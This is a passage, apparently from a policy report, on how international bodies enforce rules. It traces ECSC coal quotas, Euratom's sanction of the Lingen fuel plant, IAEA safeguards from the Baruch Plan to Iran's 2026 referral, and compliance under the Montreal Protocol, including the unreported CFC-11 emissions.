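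Jeanneney was right about the law, since the treaty made quotas depend on the Council. But the French hint of disobedience points to a deeper weakness, which is that the High Authority's power over companies depended on their governments' willingness to enforce it. If the Council had voted for quotas over French objections, the High Authority would have relied on French officials to collect fines from French mines that were keeping miners in work.

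The levy never met this resistance, because it took a small share of output from everyone. Quotas would have determined which country's miners lost their jobs. Belgium, which had the most expensive mines, was already closing pits in the Borinage district early in 1959, a few months before the High Authority proved unable to decide on a coal policy. Time's *Belgium the Black Country* reported that the Belgian prime minister, Gaston Eyskens, told angry deputies that "Belgium can no longer decide on its own coal policy" and had to accept the Community's costs along with its benefits.

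In December 1959 the High Authority fell back on a narrower power, Article 37, which covers serious disturbances in one member's economy. It used the article to partly shield Belgium's coal market from the other five members. German coal producers sued. In *Niederrheinische Bergwerks Aktiengesellschaft And Unternehmensverband Des Aachener Steinkohlenbergbaues v High Authority* (1961), the Court described Article 37 as an exceptional power that remained subject to its review.

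Article 58 eventually worked for steel. By 1980 European steelmakers were making heavy losses, and almost every government feared a price war that its own firms might not survive. The treaty power was the same as in 1959, but this time governments wanted it used. The European Commission, which had taken over the High Authority's functions in 1967, asked for a declaration of manifest crisis, and the Council agreed that October. The Commission set production quotas until 1988 and fined firms that exceeded them, including the German steelmaker Klöckner, which challenged its quotas and fines in the Court.

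### Euratom's hold on nuclear fuel

The same six states founded Euratom in 1957, alongside the European Economic Community. Monnet expected more from Euratom than from the general common market because he believed nuclear energy would transform Europe's economies and bring its peoples together. Nuclear energy fell short of those hopes, and governments kept most decisions about their reactors and nuclear waste. But control over nuclear fuel became the most lasting part of the treaty.

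Under Article 86 of its treaty, Euratom formally owns the plutonium and enriched uranium ("special fissile material") in civilian use in its member states, even when a private company has made or paid for them. Article 87 gives the holder an unlimited right to use and consume the material, subject to the treaty's rules, so a power company can load enriched fuel it buys into a reactor much as any owner would. In practice the ownership matters less than the checks attached to it. Material that governments set aside for defence is exempt from those checks, which mattered to France because it was developing nuclear weapons.

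Companies must report what nuclear material they hold, and Commission inspectors check the reports. Inspectors have access to all places, data and people concerned with the material, according to a Nuclear Threat Initiative summary. If a company refuses them entry, the Commission can ask the president of the Court of Justice for an order, and the president must decide within three days. If waiting would be dangerous, the Commission can issue the order itself and seek approval afterwards. National authorities must then make sure the inspectors get in.

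Article 83 lets the Commission punish a company with one of four sanctions. In order of severity, they are a warning, the loss of special benefits such as financial or technical help, up to four months under outside administrators chosen jointly with the government concerned, and the removal of some or all of the company's nuclear material.

A government's refusal to cooperate was harder to deal with. The treaty also set up a Supply Agency with the exclusive right to conclude contracts for nuclear fuel. According to InforMEA, a database of environmental law, France stopped informing the agency of its transactions in 1965, arguing that the treaty's supply rules had lapsed. The Commission took France to court only in 1971 and won that year, after France had ignored the rules for more than six years.

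### A forgotten pallet in Lingen

Advanced Nuclear Fuels (ANF), an American-owned company, made reactor fuel in Lingen, in north-western Germany. The European Commission's *Commission Decision of 1 August 1990* describes how the plant lost track of about 147 kilograms of low-enriched uranium material. On 8 May 1990 workers took a pallet out of storage to fetch one box, then mistakenly left it near the area for empty containers with three boxes of uranium still inside. Three days later another employee loaded the pallet onto a lorry with 72 empty containers bound for ANF's parent company in Richland, Washington. The employee in charge noticed the radioactivity labels, assumed they were out of date, and replaced them with labels marked "empty".

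The containers went by road to Luxembourg airport, then by cargo plane to Seattle. Staff in Richland found the uranium on 15 May during a routine radiation check. The seals showed that nobody could have removed any of it. ANF told the Commission the next day.

The Commission accepted that nobody had intended to divert the material, and its full annual check of the plant's stock had found only minimal differences from the books. It still judged the breach serious because ANF had exported uranium without notice and kept inaccurate records, so the Commission could not know where the material was. The uranium was enriched to less than 4 percent, far below weapons grade, but the Commission noted that someone could enrich it further. It considered a warning too weak and put the company under administration for the full four months.

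The administrators' task covered only nuclear accounting and controls, but within it they could see every document, enter every office and give "any instructions whatsoever" to managers and staff. Germany agreed to their appointment in a letter of 15 August (European Commission 1990), and they started on 21 August.

ANF sued to annul the sanction on 6 October. Under Article 83 an appeal suspends a sanction, as an appeal to the International Court of Justice suspends most decisions of the aviation council, but the European Court of Justice can lift a Euratom suspension. The Commission asked for this in November. ANF replied that it had already improved its checks and that the Commission could have sent inspectors instead, but it did not oppose the administration continuing. The court ordered immediate enforcement on 7 December (*Order of the Court*, 1990), two weeks before the four-month administration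 was due to end. A company determined to resist could have kept the administrators out for most of the second half of their term.

The Court dismissed ANF's case in its final judgment on 21 January 1993. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Nuclear Law Bulletin No. 52* (1993) summarises two of ANF's arguments. ANF said that a simple error could not be a serious violation. The judges answered that any failure to meet the accounting rules broke the treaty and could bring a sanction, and that ANF's failure had obstructed the Commission's controls. ANF also said that the breach had ended, and that it had reorganised its procedures, before the Commission acted. The judges found nothing in Article 83 that limited sanctions to continuing breaches. If sanctions were limited in that way, a company could avoid punishment for any single lapse by correcting it quickly. The European Court of Justice's *Judgment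 of the Court (Sixth Chamber) 21 January 1993* (1993) lists a third argument, that the sanction was disproportionate.

The judgment settled that an international authority could punish a private company for careless bookkeeping, without proof of intent or harm. The case was a weaker test of the Commission's power, because ANF reported itself and the German government cooperated. The European Commission has also used Article 83 against operators with closer ties to their governments. *Commission Decision of 15 February 2006* (2006) was directed at the operator of Sellafield, Britain's largest nuclear site, for inadequate accounting, though the Commission had found no loss of material. *Commission Decision (Euratom) 2021/1802* (2021) concerned a Portuguese research centre.

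### Whether such powers need a united region

Kilb (2015), a Euratom official, offers some support for the view that such powers can exist only inside a region that is integrating politically. *Nuclear safeguards in the European Atomic Energy Community (EURATOM)* attributes the Commission's "extraordinary legal powers" to the supranational character of European integration, which it contrasts with classic international organisations, and finds a parallel only in the European Union's competition law. It also credits these powers for the fact that no major diversion of nuclear material has been detected since 1958. That record is weak evidence of their effect, because most members had little wish to divert civilian fuel, and France, which wanted a bomb, could legally keep military material outside the system.

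The history of the 1950s complicates the objection. The coal and steel treaty came before the common market, when West Germany was still under occupation law, so its powers helped to start European integration rather than growing out of it. Even governments that favoured European unity could refuse to give up further powers, such as control of their soldiers or their miners' jobs. In 1954, for example, the French parliament rejected a plan for a common army among the same six countries.

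National courts also enforce some international decisions outside Europe. More than 150 states have joined a World Bank convention that obliges their courts to treat awards of money in investment disputes as final domestic judgments. States can therefore agree to enforce international payment orders without sharing a political project. They have been much less willing to let international officials give orders inside a company. Even the International Seabed Authority, which licenses mining firms, requires a state to sponsor each private applicant.

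The objection is strongest on access and day-to-day control. Inspectors and administrators in Lingen could rely on a government that accepted the Court's rulings across many subjects and had no reason to risk that relationship over one factory. A government with fewer ties to the other members would have less to lose by protecting its company. Britain left Euratom when it left the European Union in 2020, although the nuclear treaty is legally separate. At the start of 2021, a British regulator took over Euratom's safeguards work at Sellafield.

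## Nuclear material: the International Atomic Energy Agency

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), cited in calls for an "IAEA for AI", checks that governments have not diverted civilian nuclear material to weapons. These checks are called safeguards. Its inspectors do much the same work as Euratom's, but many of the states they visit are rivals or enemies that share no market or court. The inspectors can discover a breach, but only the UN Security Council can force a government to end it, and China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States can each veto the Council's decisions.

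### The Baruch Plan

In 1946 only the United States had atomic bombs, and it expected other countries to learn how to build them within several years. On 14 June its representative, Bernard Baruch, proposed an international authority to a new UN commission (Atomic Archive, *The Baruch Plan*, 1946). The authority would own or manage every dangerous nuclear activity, starting with uranium in the ground, and would license and inspect all other nuclear activities. Baruch argued that ownership would make inspection easier. If only the authority could lawfully run a plant that made bomb material, any such plant run by someone else would be a violation, and inspectors would not have to work out what its owners intended.

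Baruch also wanted swift punishment. "There must be no veto to protect those who violate their solemn agreements," he told the commission. A country that seized one of the authority's plants might have a bomb within a year, which left little time for debate in the Security Council.

The Soviet Union refused to give up its veto and wanted the bomb banned before any system of control was set up. The United States offered to stop making bombs and dispose of those it had only after the controls were working. The American plan would have required Moscow to open its territory and abandon its own bomb project while the United States was still armed, whereas the Soviet plan would have required Washington to disarm before it knew whether inspection worked.

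At the end of December, ten members of the commission voted for Baruch's proposals, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, according to the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*. The Soviet veto in the Security Council made that majority useless. The US Department of Energy's *International Control* calls the plan "a dead letter by early 1947". The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949.

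### Fuel in return for inspection

By 1953 Britain had the bomb too, and secrecy no longer protected the American lead. That December President Dwight Eisenhower offered the UN General Assembly a much smaller bargain, known as Atoms for Peace, which would not require any country to give up weapons. Governments would give some of their nuclear material to an international agency, which would share it out for electricity, medicine and farming.

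The IAEA opened on that basis in 1957. Under its Statute, a government that wants help with a reactor can ask the agency for fuel and equipment. In return, the government promises not to use them for any military purpose, submits its designs, keeps records and admits inspectors "at all times to all places and data" that they need to see. If the government breaks the agreement and does not correct the breach, the agency can take the material back.

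These rights covered only the project itself, so a country could run one reactor under inspection and another without it. The shared stock of fuel stayed small because countries that sold reactors preferred to deal directly with their customers. They then asked the IAEA to inspect those reactors, as the Statute allowed. The agency therefore carried out inspections but supplied little fuel, so it had little to withhold.

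India, Israel and Pakistan still accept safeguards only on particular plants and materials. *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*, in Nuclear Engineering International, reports that the IAEA concluded the safeguarded items in these countries had stayed in peaceful use. This conclusion can hold even if a country builds bombs from other material. India and Pakistan have tested nuclear weapons, and Israel has never confirmed or denied having them.

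### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, extended safeguards from single projects to whole countries. A state without nuclear weapons promises never to acquire them and accepts safeguards on all the nuclear material in its peaceful activities. In return, the treaty confirms its right to civilian nuclear technology, and the states that have nuclear weapons promise to negotiate towards disarmament.

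The treaty exempts the five states that exploded a nuclear device before 1967, which are also the five permanent members of the Security Council. They let the IAEA inspect some civilian plants under "voluntary offers", but can withdraw material from safeguards.

Other governments accepted this unequal deal largely because each wanted to know that its neighbours were not building a bomb. West Germany and Japan also worried that inspections would expose their industrial secrets and impose costs that American competitors escaped. In response, the United States offered in 1967 to open its own civilian plants to inspection. The standard safeguards agreement of 1971 addressed the same concerns by limiting routine inspections to agreed points in plants that the state had declared. This limit helped persuade industrial countries to accept the agreement, but it also let Iraq hide a weapons programme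 twenty years later.

### Checking the books

Safeguards start with a declaration. The government lists its nuclear material and gives the agency the design of every plant that handles it. Each plant then keeps accounts, much as a shop keeps track of stock, and measures what it holds at regular intervals. Inspectors check a simple sum:

opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock = material unaccounted for

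Suppose a fuel factory begins the year with 400 kg of uranium-235, the type of uranium that sustains a chain reaction. It receives 250 kg and ships 230 kg, so it should have 420 kg left. If it measures 418.5 kg, 1.5 kg is unaccounted for. Some of the gap may come from dust in the pipes or an error in the scales, so inspectors compare it with the error expected from the plant's instruments. A perfect balance proves little by itself, because a dishonest operator could falsify both the expected and the measured figures. Inspectors therefore weigh containers and take samples themselves.

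Inspectors use seals and cameras so that they don't have to measure everything again. If the seal on a container is intact and the camera has recorded nobody touching it, the last measurement still holds. The agency calls this "continuity of knowledge". In 2025 it carried out nearly 3,000 verifications in the field, maintained nearly 1,400 cameras and checked more than 24,000 seals, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026).

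The agency also has to decide how large a loss it must be able to detect. Its unit is the "significant quantity", which is 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium (at least 20 percent uranium-235), 75 kg of uranium-235 in less enriched uranium, or 8 kg of plutonium. Each is the approximate amount at which the agency cannot rule out that someone could make a bomb, allowing for losses in processing. Moore (2025), in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, warns against reading these figures as the minimum for a bomb. The US Department of Energy uses 4 kg for plutonium. If the IAEA did the same, it would need to inspect plutonium about twice as often, and Moore notes that the cost makes any change politically difficult.

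Accounting works less well in very large plants. If a plant separates 8,000 kg of plutonium a year and measures it to within 1 percent, the annual total is uncertain by 80 kg either way, which is ten significant quantities. Inspectors therefore have to rely more heavily on cameras, seals and instruments inside these plants.

Just before Israel and the United States attacked Iran in June 2025, the IAEA estimated that Iran's most enriched stock was 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to as much as 60 percent. At 60 percent, that stock would contain about 265 kg of uranium-235, or 10.6 significant quantities of 25 kg each. The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council* accordingly reported that Iran had enough for ten weapons if it enriched the material further. The uranium that went missing from the Lingen plant in 1990 contained less than 6 kg of uranium-235,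 under a tenth of a significant quantity for material of that kind.

### Iraq, North Korea and the Additional Protocol

Iraq had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and twice a year inspectors visited its nuclear centre at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad, and found the declared material in order. After Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991, the Security Council ordered it to give up its weapons programmes and gave inspectors far wider powers. They discovered that Iraq had been secretly enriching uranium, partly with large electromagnets. When they tried to photograph lorries carrying the equipment away, Iraqi soldiers fired warning shots. Some of the work had gone on at Tuwaitha, in buildings that routine inspections did not cover.

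The accounts showed whether declared material was missing, as the 1971 agreement required. They could not show whether Iraq had material or plants that it had never declared.

North Korea tested the agency's power to inspect undeclared sites. In 1992 it declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium on a single occasion. Chemical analysis of inspectors' samples suggested that it had separated plutonium several times and therefore had more than it declared. American satellite photographs showed two undeclared sites that seemed to hold the waste. In February 1993 the IAEA's director general, Hans Blix, asked for a special inspection of both under the standard agreement, which lets the agency seek access beyond declared plants. North Korea said the sites were military, refused, and announced in March that it would leave the treaty.

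The IAEA's governing Board reported North Korea to the Security Council in April. In May the Council called on it to comply but imposed no penalty, and China abstained. North Korea suspended its withdrawal while it negotiated with the United States, left in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. In November 2026 Rafael Grossi, the director general, told the Board that North Korea was expanding its enrichment plant at Yongbyon, according to An ninh Thủ đô's *Tổng giám đốc IAEA nói gì về hoạt động làm giàu urani*. The inspectors had detected North Korea's false declaration from traces of material, which is about as well as verification can work. The IAEA has not demanded a special inspection from an unwilling state since that case. The chemical weapons treaty has a comparable tool, the challenge inspection.

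The Board's main remedy was the Additional Protocol, a model agreement it approved in 1997. A state that accepts the protocol must also declare activities that involve no nuclear material, such as making centrifuges, the spinning machines that enrich uranium. Inspectors can visit more places at short notice, often 24 hours, and swab surfaces for particles that reveal past nuclear work. With this information, the agency can judge whether the state has undeclared material, as well as whether its declared stock is intact.

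More than 140 states have brought into force the protocol that the Board designed after Iraq, but it is voluntary, so the states that others most want to watch can decline it. Iran signed it in 2003, applied it for about two years and again from 2016 to 2021, and never ratified it.

### From the Board to the Security Council

Under the Statute, inspectors report a breach to the director general, who reports it to the Board, a group of 35 governments. If the Board finds non-compliance, it calls on the state to comply and reports the matter to all members, the Security Council and the UN General Assembly. The Board decides by a simple majority of those voting, so no single government can block a finding. Its own penalties are modest. It can cut off assistance, ask for the return of equipment, and recommend that the members suspend the offender's rights in the agency.

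VCDNP (2022), a research centre in Vienna, counted six cases of non-compliance up to 2022. The table adds the Board's second finding against Iran.

| State | Finding | Breach | Response of the Security Council |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq | 1991 | Secret enrichment programme | Already enforcing disarmament after the Gulf War |
| Romania | 1992 | Plutonium work under its former dictatorship, which the new government disclosed | None |
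| North Korea | 1993 | False declaration and refusal of inspection | Appeal to comply; sanctions only after the 2006 test |
| Libya | 2004 | Secret weapons programme, which it disclosed and gave up | Welcomed the decision |
| Iran | 2005 | Undeclared material and enrichment work | Sanctions from December 2006 |
| Syria | 2011 | Probable reactor that Israel had bombed in 2007 | None |
| Iran | 2025 | Unexplained uranium at undeclared sites | Met in October 2026 |

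The Council has acted forcefully in the rare cases when none of its five permanent members chose to protect the offender. The Board also has discretion. In 2004 South Korea admitted that its scientists had secretly enriched a tiny amount of uranium, some of it to 77 percent. The Board expressed concern but made no finding of non-compliance.

Syria's case began to progress only after its government fell. In September 2026 the UK government's *Syria* (2026) praised the new authorities for helping the IAEA settle questions that had been open for fifteen years.

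### Iran, 2005 to 2025

In 2002 an Iranian opposition group revealed that Iran was building an enrichment plant at Natanz. The Board found Iran in non-compliance in September 2005 and voted the following February to report it to the Security Council, with Russia and China in favour. *IAEA Referral to UNSC Revives a Two-Decade Dispute as War Complicates Diplomacy*, published by the Iranian-American advocacy group NIAC, describes what followed. In July 2006 the Council ordered Iran to suspend enrichment. When Iran carried on, the Council imposed sanctions that December and widened them in 2007, 2008 and 2010.

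In a 2015 deal with Germany and the five permanent members of the UN Security Council, Iran agreed to enrich uranium to no more than 3.67 percent and to apply the Additional Protocol in exchange for relief from sanctions. The negotiators designed the deal so that a veto could not protect Iran if it broke the terms. If a party to the deal complained of a serious breach, the old sanctions would return after thirty days unless the Council voted to keep them off. Any permanent member could veto that vote, which would bring the sanctions back.

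The United States left the deal in 2018. Iran began to exceed the deal's limits a year later and was enriching uranium to 60 percent by 2021. It also failed to explain traces of uranium that inspectors had found at sites it had never declared. On 12 June 2025 the Board again found Iran in non-compliance, by 19 votes to 3. Eleven members abstained and two did not vote, according to a BBC report in the Saudi Gazette. The Board put off reporting Iran to the Council to give the country time to cooperate.

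Israel started bombing Iranian nuclear sites the next day, and the United States joined in on 22 June. The IAEA stopped its inspections when the attacks began and withdrew all its inspectors by the end of the month. Iran's parliament passed a law suspending cooperation. According to The Times of Israel's *UN agency can’t confirm Iran hasn’t diverted nuclear material from peaceful activity*, inspectors had planned to visit a newly declared enrichment plant at Isfahan on 13 June, the day the bombing started, and the agency still does not know exactly where the plant is.

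### The referral of 2026

Inspections partly resumed after Grossi and Iran's foreign minister reached an agreement in Cairo in September 2025. Inspectors returned to undamaged sites, including the Bushehr power plant and a research reactor in Tehran, according to Castanet's *UN watchdog hasn't been able to verify Iran's stockpile*. Britain, France and Germany had meanwhile used the 2015 procedure to bring back the old sanctions. The Council rejected a draft that would have permanently ended six earlier resolutions. Denmark's representative voted against it, calling the return of sanctions a consequence of Iran's non-compliance, according to the United Nations' *10,001st Meeting*. Iran then stopped carrying out the Cairo agreement and formally ended it in November after the Board passed another resolution. The 2015 procedure had avoided a veto, as designed, but it did not get inspectors into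 the bombed sites.

A new war with the United States and Israel began on 28 February 2026. On 9 September the Board finally reported Iran to the Security Council, by 23 votes to 3 with 8 abstentions. Russia and China, which had supported the referral twenty years earlier, voted against this one, as did Niger. They said the decision had no legal basis and would politicise a technical matter, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026). Khaleej Times' *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council over nuclear 'non-compliance'* (2026) quoted Ali Vaez of the International Crisis Group, a research organisation on conflict, who called the referral "an exercise in futility" because Russia and China could block any action.

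The Council met on 27 October, and Grossi asked Iran to admit inspectors without further delay. On 13 November he reported that the IAEA could not conclude that Iran had diverted no declared nuclear material, which is not a finding that Iran had diverted some. To complete the balance for the 440.9 kg, the agency needs a closing stock, which nobody outside Iran can measure. Inspectors have also lost track of 8,599.6 kg of less enriched uranium, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*.

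### Who caused the breakdown

Iran's government blames the attacks. In *Statement by H.E Reza Najafi before the Board of Governors*, Najafi (2025), Iran's ambassador to the agency, pointed out that the IAEA had itself withdrawn its inspectors for safety. He said that no country had ever had to apply safeguards at plants that another state had just bombed. He argued that Iran could not safely send in even its own technicians, because the damaged sites were probably contaminated and the attackers were threatening to return. He also asked why the Board had never condemned attacks on plants under IAEA safeguards. Xinhua's *Iran slams IAEA board resolution referring nuclear issue to UN Security Council* (2026) reported that the foreign ministry went further in September 2026 and said the so-called non-compliance itself stemmed from the attacks.

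Iran also argues that its attackers have used inspections as cover. Military action has twice followed IAEA findings, and in November 2026 Iran protested against a $20 million American reward for information about its nuclear work, saying it could tempt inspectors to spy. In 1999, American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used UN weapons inspections in Iraq to eavesdrop on the Iraqi government.

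The Western governments reply that the breach came first. The Board found Iran in breach the day before the first bombs fell, over questions Iran had failed to answer since 2019. The governments add that a state cannot suspend its safeguards agreement under any circumstances. In the UK government's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran* (2026), France, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States say that the IAEA sees no technical or safety reason to keep inspectors out. The EU sees "no credible civilian justification" for so much highly enriched uranium, according to the EEAS's *EU Statement on Agenda item 6 (d)* (2026). Iran must also send the agency a special report on its material after an event such as an attack, and has not done so.

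The dates support the Western governments on the 2025 finding, because the failure began six years before the attacks. Iran has a stronger case on the loss of access. Inspectors were in its plants almost every day until the strikes, and the United States, one of the governments demanding their return, had bombed those plants. Britain, France and Germany can say that they took no part in the strikes.

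Iran has less excuse for withholding the special report, because it could write one without opening a dangerous building. But a report that gave the uranium's location would also show the American and Israeli air forces where to strike. The Statute forbids the agency's staff to disclose confidential information, and Grossi promised Iran in November to try to protect it. Neither protection would reassure a government that expects another attack, because the United States is on the Board.

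Grossi has suggested that Iran readmit inspectors in gradual steps. Murphy (2026) reported in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* that Iran had ruled out regular monitoring "under the present circumstances" and that inspectors reached only Bushehr in the last quarter. Iran's president, Masoud Pezeshkian, has offered to accept verification as part of a wider diplomatic agreement. The central term of such an agreement would be a promise that nobody will bomb a site after inspectors have left, which the IAEA has no power to make.

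## The ozone layer: the Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol, a 1987 treaty on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, lets its 198 parties tighten the limits on a listed chemical by a vote that binds every party, including those that vote against. Within five years of signing, governments had replaced a promise to halve the use of five chemicals with a ban, without holding a vote. The protocol has no inspectors like those of the International Atomic Energy Agency.

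### A modest start

Ozone in the upper atmosphere absorbs ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer and cataracts and damages crops. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then used in refrigerators, aerosol cans and insulating foam, drift upwards and break ozone down. Governments responded in March 1985 with the Vienna Convention, which provided for research and data exchange but did not require cuts in CFCs. Two months later British scientists reported that ozone over Antarctica was thinning drastically each spring.

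The Montreal Protocol followed in September 1987 and took effect in January 1989. Developed countries agreed to halve their consumption of five CFCs by the end of the 1990s and to freeze their consumption of halons, which are used in fire extinguishers. "Consumption" in the treaty means production plus imports minus exports, so officials can calculate it from factory and customs records. Mostafa Tolba, who then ran the UN Environment Programme, later called the protocol a "start and strengthen" agreement, according to The New Indian Express' *Climate action whose time is here*.

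### Tightening the limits without ratification

Article 2(9) of the treaty sets out how the parties can change the limits, a process they call adjustment. A government's proposal must reach the other parties at least six months before the meeting that will decide on it. The treaty text published by METI, Japan's industry ministry, requires the parties to make every effort to reach consensus, and allows a two-thirds vote only "as a last resort". The decision binds all parties, and a party can avoid a new limit only by leaving the treaty. The decision normally takes effect six months after the UN circulates it, according to the article as quoted in the International Environmental Agreements Database's *Adjustments to Annex E of The Montreal Protocol*.

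Under the 1987 text, the two-thirds majority also had to represent at least half of the parties' total consumption. The United States, Western Europe and Japan used most of the world's CFCs, so together they could block any change. An amendment agreed in London in 1990 replaced that test with separate majorities of the developing and the developed parties, according to the text held by the Ozone Secretariat, the treaty's small staff in Nairobi. If 110 developing and 40 developed countries vote, a proposal needs 100 votes, including at least 56 from developing countries and 21 from developed ones. The developing countries could supply all 100 votes themselves, but 20 developed countries could still block the proposal.

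The London meeting also adopted the first adjustment on 29 June 1990, and the new limits took effect on 7 March 1991 (Marine Mammal Commission's *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol on Substances That Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990)). The table gives the limits on the five original CFCs for developed countries, as a share of each country's 1986 consumption.

| Decision | In force | Limits |
|---|---|---|
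| Original treaty, 1987 | January 1989 | 80% from mid-1993, 50% from mid-1998 |
| London adjustment, 1990 | March 1991 | 50% from 1995, 15% from 1997, zero from 2000 |
| Copenhagen adjustment, 1992 | September 1993 | 25% from 1994, zero from 1996 |

Adding a chemical to the treaty takes longer, because it requires an amendment that governments must ratify. At the same London meeting, the parties adopted an amendment adding ten more CFCs and two solvents. It came into force in August 1992, seventeen months after the adjustment, and at first bound only a minority of the parties. In *Decision XIX/6* in 2007, the parties used an adjustment to speed up the phase-out of hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), weaker ozone-destroying gases that had replaced CFCs. Developing countries had to freeze their use of HCFCs in 2013 and end nearly all of it by 2030, ten years earlier than planned, but the adjustment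 could bind only states that had already ratified the amendments bringing HCFCs under control.

The parties to the Montreal Protocol have never voted on anything, so no government has ever lost a vote under Article 2(9). In November 2025, Czechia nominated itself for a committee seat. Two dozen governments spoke in its support, but Russia and Kyrgyzstan objected, and the meeting postponed the question for eight months. In July 2026 Megumi Seki, who heads the secretariat, said she hoped the parties would not have to vote on the seat, because a vote "would be a first under the Montreal Protocol", in the words of Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–17 July 2026* (2026). The parties then filled the seat by acclamation.

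It is therefore hard to say how much the voting rule contributes. A government that expects to lose a vote has reason to bargain for more time or money instead of blocking a proposal, which may explain why adjustments have passed by consensus. But the parties dislike outvoting one another, and a determined minority can use that reluctance to delay decisions.

### What made joining pay

In 1987 developing countries used few CFCs, but China and India were starting to put refrigerators in hundreds of millions of homes. If they had stayed outside the treaty, their factories could have cancelled out the cuts made elsewhere, and CFC producers could have moved there.

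Article 4 penalised countries that stayed out of the treaty by restricting their trade with the parties. From 1990 the parties had to ban imports of the listed chemicals from non-parties, and from 1993 they had to ban exports to them as well. The parties also agreed to ban imports of products containing CFCs, such as refrigerators and air conditioners. As more countries joined, a country outside the treaty lost more suppliers and customers. South Korea, a large exporter of appliances, joined in 1992 as the bans on products approached. The treaty exempted non-parties that could show they kept to its limits, so a country could avoid the bans without joining.

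Trade bans alone might not have persuaded China or India to join, since both had large home markets and could make CFCs themselves. Both refused to join on the 1987 terms. In London in 1990 the parties created the Multilateral Fund, through which developed countries pay the "incremental costs" of compliance in developing ones. If an ordinary new production line would have cost a factory $3 million and a CFC-free line costs $4 million, the Fund can pay the extra million. Donors promised $160 million for the first three years and another $80 million if China and India joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. Seven developing and seven developed countries sit on the committee that runs the Fund, so the donors cannot dictate how it spends the money.

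Developing countries that used less than 0.3 kilograms of the controlled substances per person a year received a ten-year grace period before the main cuts applied to them. This did little harm to the ozone layer because their use was low to begin with.

The structure of the industry also helped. A few chemical companies made most of the world's CFCs, and the largest, DuPont, made about a quarter. These companies had the laboratories to develop substitutes, but the substitutes cost more, and customers had no reason to buy them while CFCs remained legal. The protocol's binding schedule for cutting CFCs created a market for the substitutes. In 1988 DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs.

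Downs and colleagues would consider some of this cooperation shallow, meaning that it required little that states would not have done anyway. An American government analysis in the 1980s had found that cutting CFCs would benefit the United States far more than it cost, even if no other country acted, so the treaty was fairly shallow for the United States. The argument fits China and India poorly, because both had refused to join the treaty without the Fund and both went on to close an industry that they had been expanding.

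### Help first, penalties later

The Vienna Convention allows one party to bring a case against another over an alleged breach, as governments do in trade disputes, through arbitration or at the International Court of Justice, but no government has brought such a case. The parties instead set up a non-compliance procedure in Copenhagen in 1992 and revised it in 1998.

Every government reports its production, imports and exports to the secretariat each year, and most breaches are found in these reports. By the end of October 2025, 194 of the 198 parties had reported their figures for 2024 (Earth Negotiations Bulletin, *Summary report, 3–7 November 2025*, 2025). A party can also complain about another, and the secretariat must send the complaint to the accused government within two weeks so that it can reply (Ozone Secretariat, *Annex II*, 1998). A government that expects to miss a limit can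 report itself.

An Implementation Committee of ten parties, two from each UN regional group, examines the case and makes recommendations to the full meeting of the parties, which decides. The meeting chooses from a graded list of responses: (A) assistance, such as money, equipment or training; (B) a formal caution; and (C) suspension of rights under the treaty, including the right to trade in the chemical concerned. A government in breach usually agrees to a plan with yearly targets, and the committee checks its progress against them.

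### Russia and its neighbours

The first serious test came from countries that could not meet the January 1996 deadline. Although their economies had collapsed, the treaty classed the former Soviet republics and their neighbours as developed, so they had neither a grace period nor access to the Multilateral Fund. In May 1995 Belarus, Bulgaria, Poland, Russia and Ukraine told the other parties that they would have trouble complying and asked for more time. The Implementation Committee treated this as a self-report and opened the non-compliance procedure.

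Russia mattered most, because it still made CFCs on a large scale and exported them. In December 1995 the parties agreed to support international aid for Russia if it supplied better data and a detailed plan for ending its production. They also restricted its exports to keep cheap Russian CFCs out of Western markets that were about to close. Russia objected to these restrictions. The meeting recorded the objection and adopted the decision anyway, again without a vote.

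The money came mainly from the Global Environment Facility, an international fund for environmental projects, whose managers consulted the committee's recommendations before releasing funds. In 1998 ten governments also agreed to help pay for closing the Russian factories, through a scheme run by the World Bank. Production stopped in December 2000, almost five years late, and in the meantime smugglers had sold Russian CFCs in the West.

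Russia complied because it needed the money that compliance brought, and because its industry was already shrinking. The restrictions on its exports gave the parties some leverage, but a richer or more hostile government could have refused the aid and ignored the committee.

### The CFC-11 that nobody reported

Developing countries also had to stop producing CFCs by 2010, and according to official figures they did. Scientists at the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration continued to measure the gases at remote stations such as Mauna Loa in Hawaii. CFC-11, once common in insulating foam, stays in the air for about fifty years, so its concentration should fall slowly and predictably after production ends. Stephen Montzka and colleagues reported in *Nature* in 2018 that the decline had slowed by about half after 2012. They calculated that annual emissions had risen by about 13,000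 tonnes (±5,000), or roughly a quarter, although governments had reported almost no production since 2006.

Old refrigerators and buildings still leak CFC-11, but the rise in emissions was too large for leaks to be a likely explanation. Montzka's team concluded that someone was probably making new CFC-11. The team couldn't identify the country because its stations were too remote, though the pattern in the measurements pointed to eastern Asia.

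Matthew Rigby and colleagues estimated in *Nature* in 2019 that eastern China emitted about 7,000 tonnes a year more CFC-11 in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012. They combined models of the wind with measurements from the South Korean island of Jeju and the Japanese island of Hateruma, where stations record spikes when polluted air blows in from the mainland. The increase in eastern China came mostly from around the provinces of Shandong and Hebei, and accounted for at least 40 to 60 percent of the global rise. The rest might have come from other parts of China or from regions without nearby stations. The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, had already found Chinese foam makers who admitted to buying illegal CFC-11 because it was cheaper and worked well.

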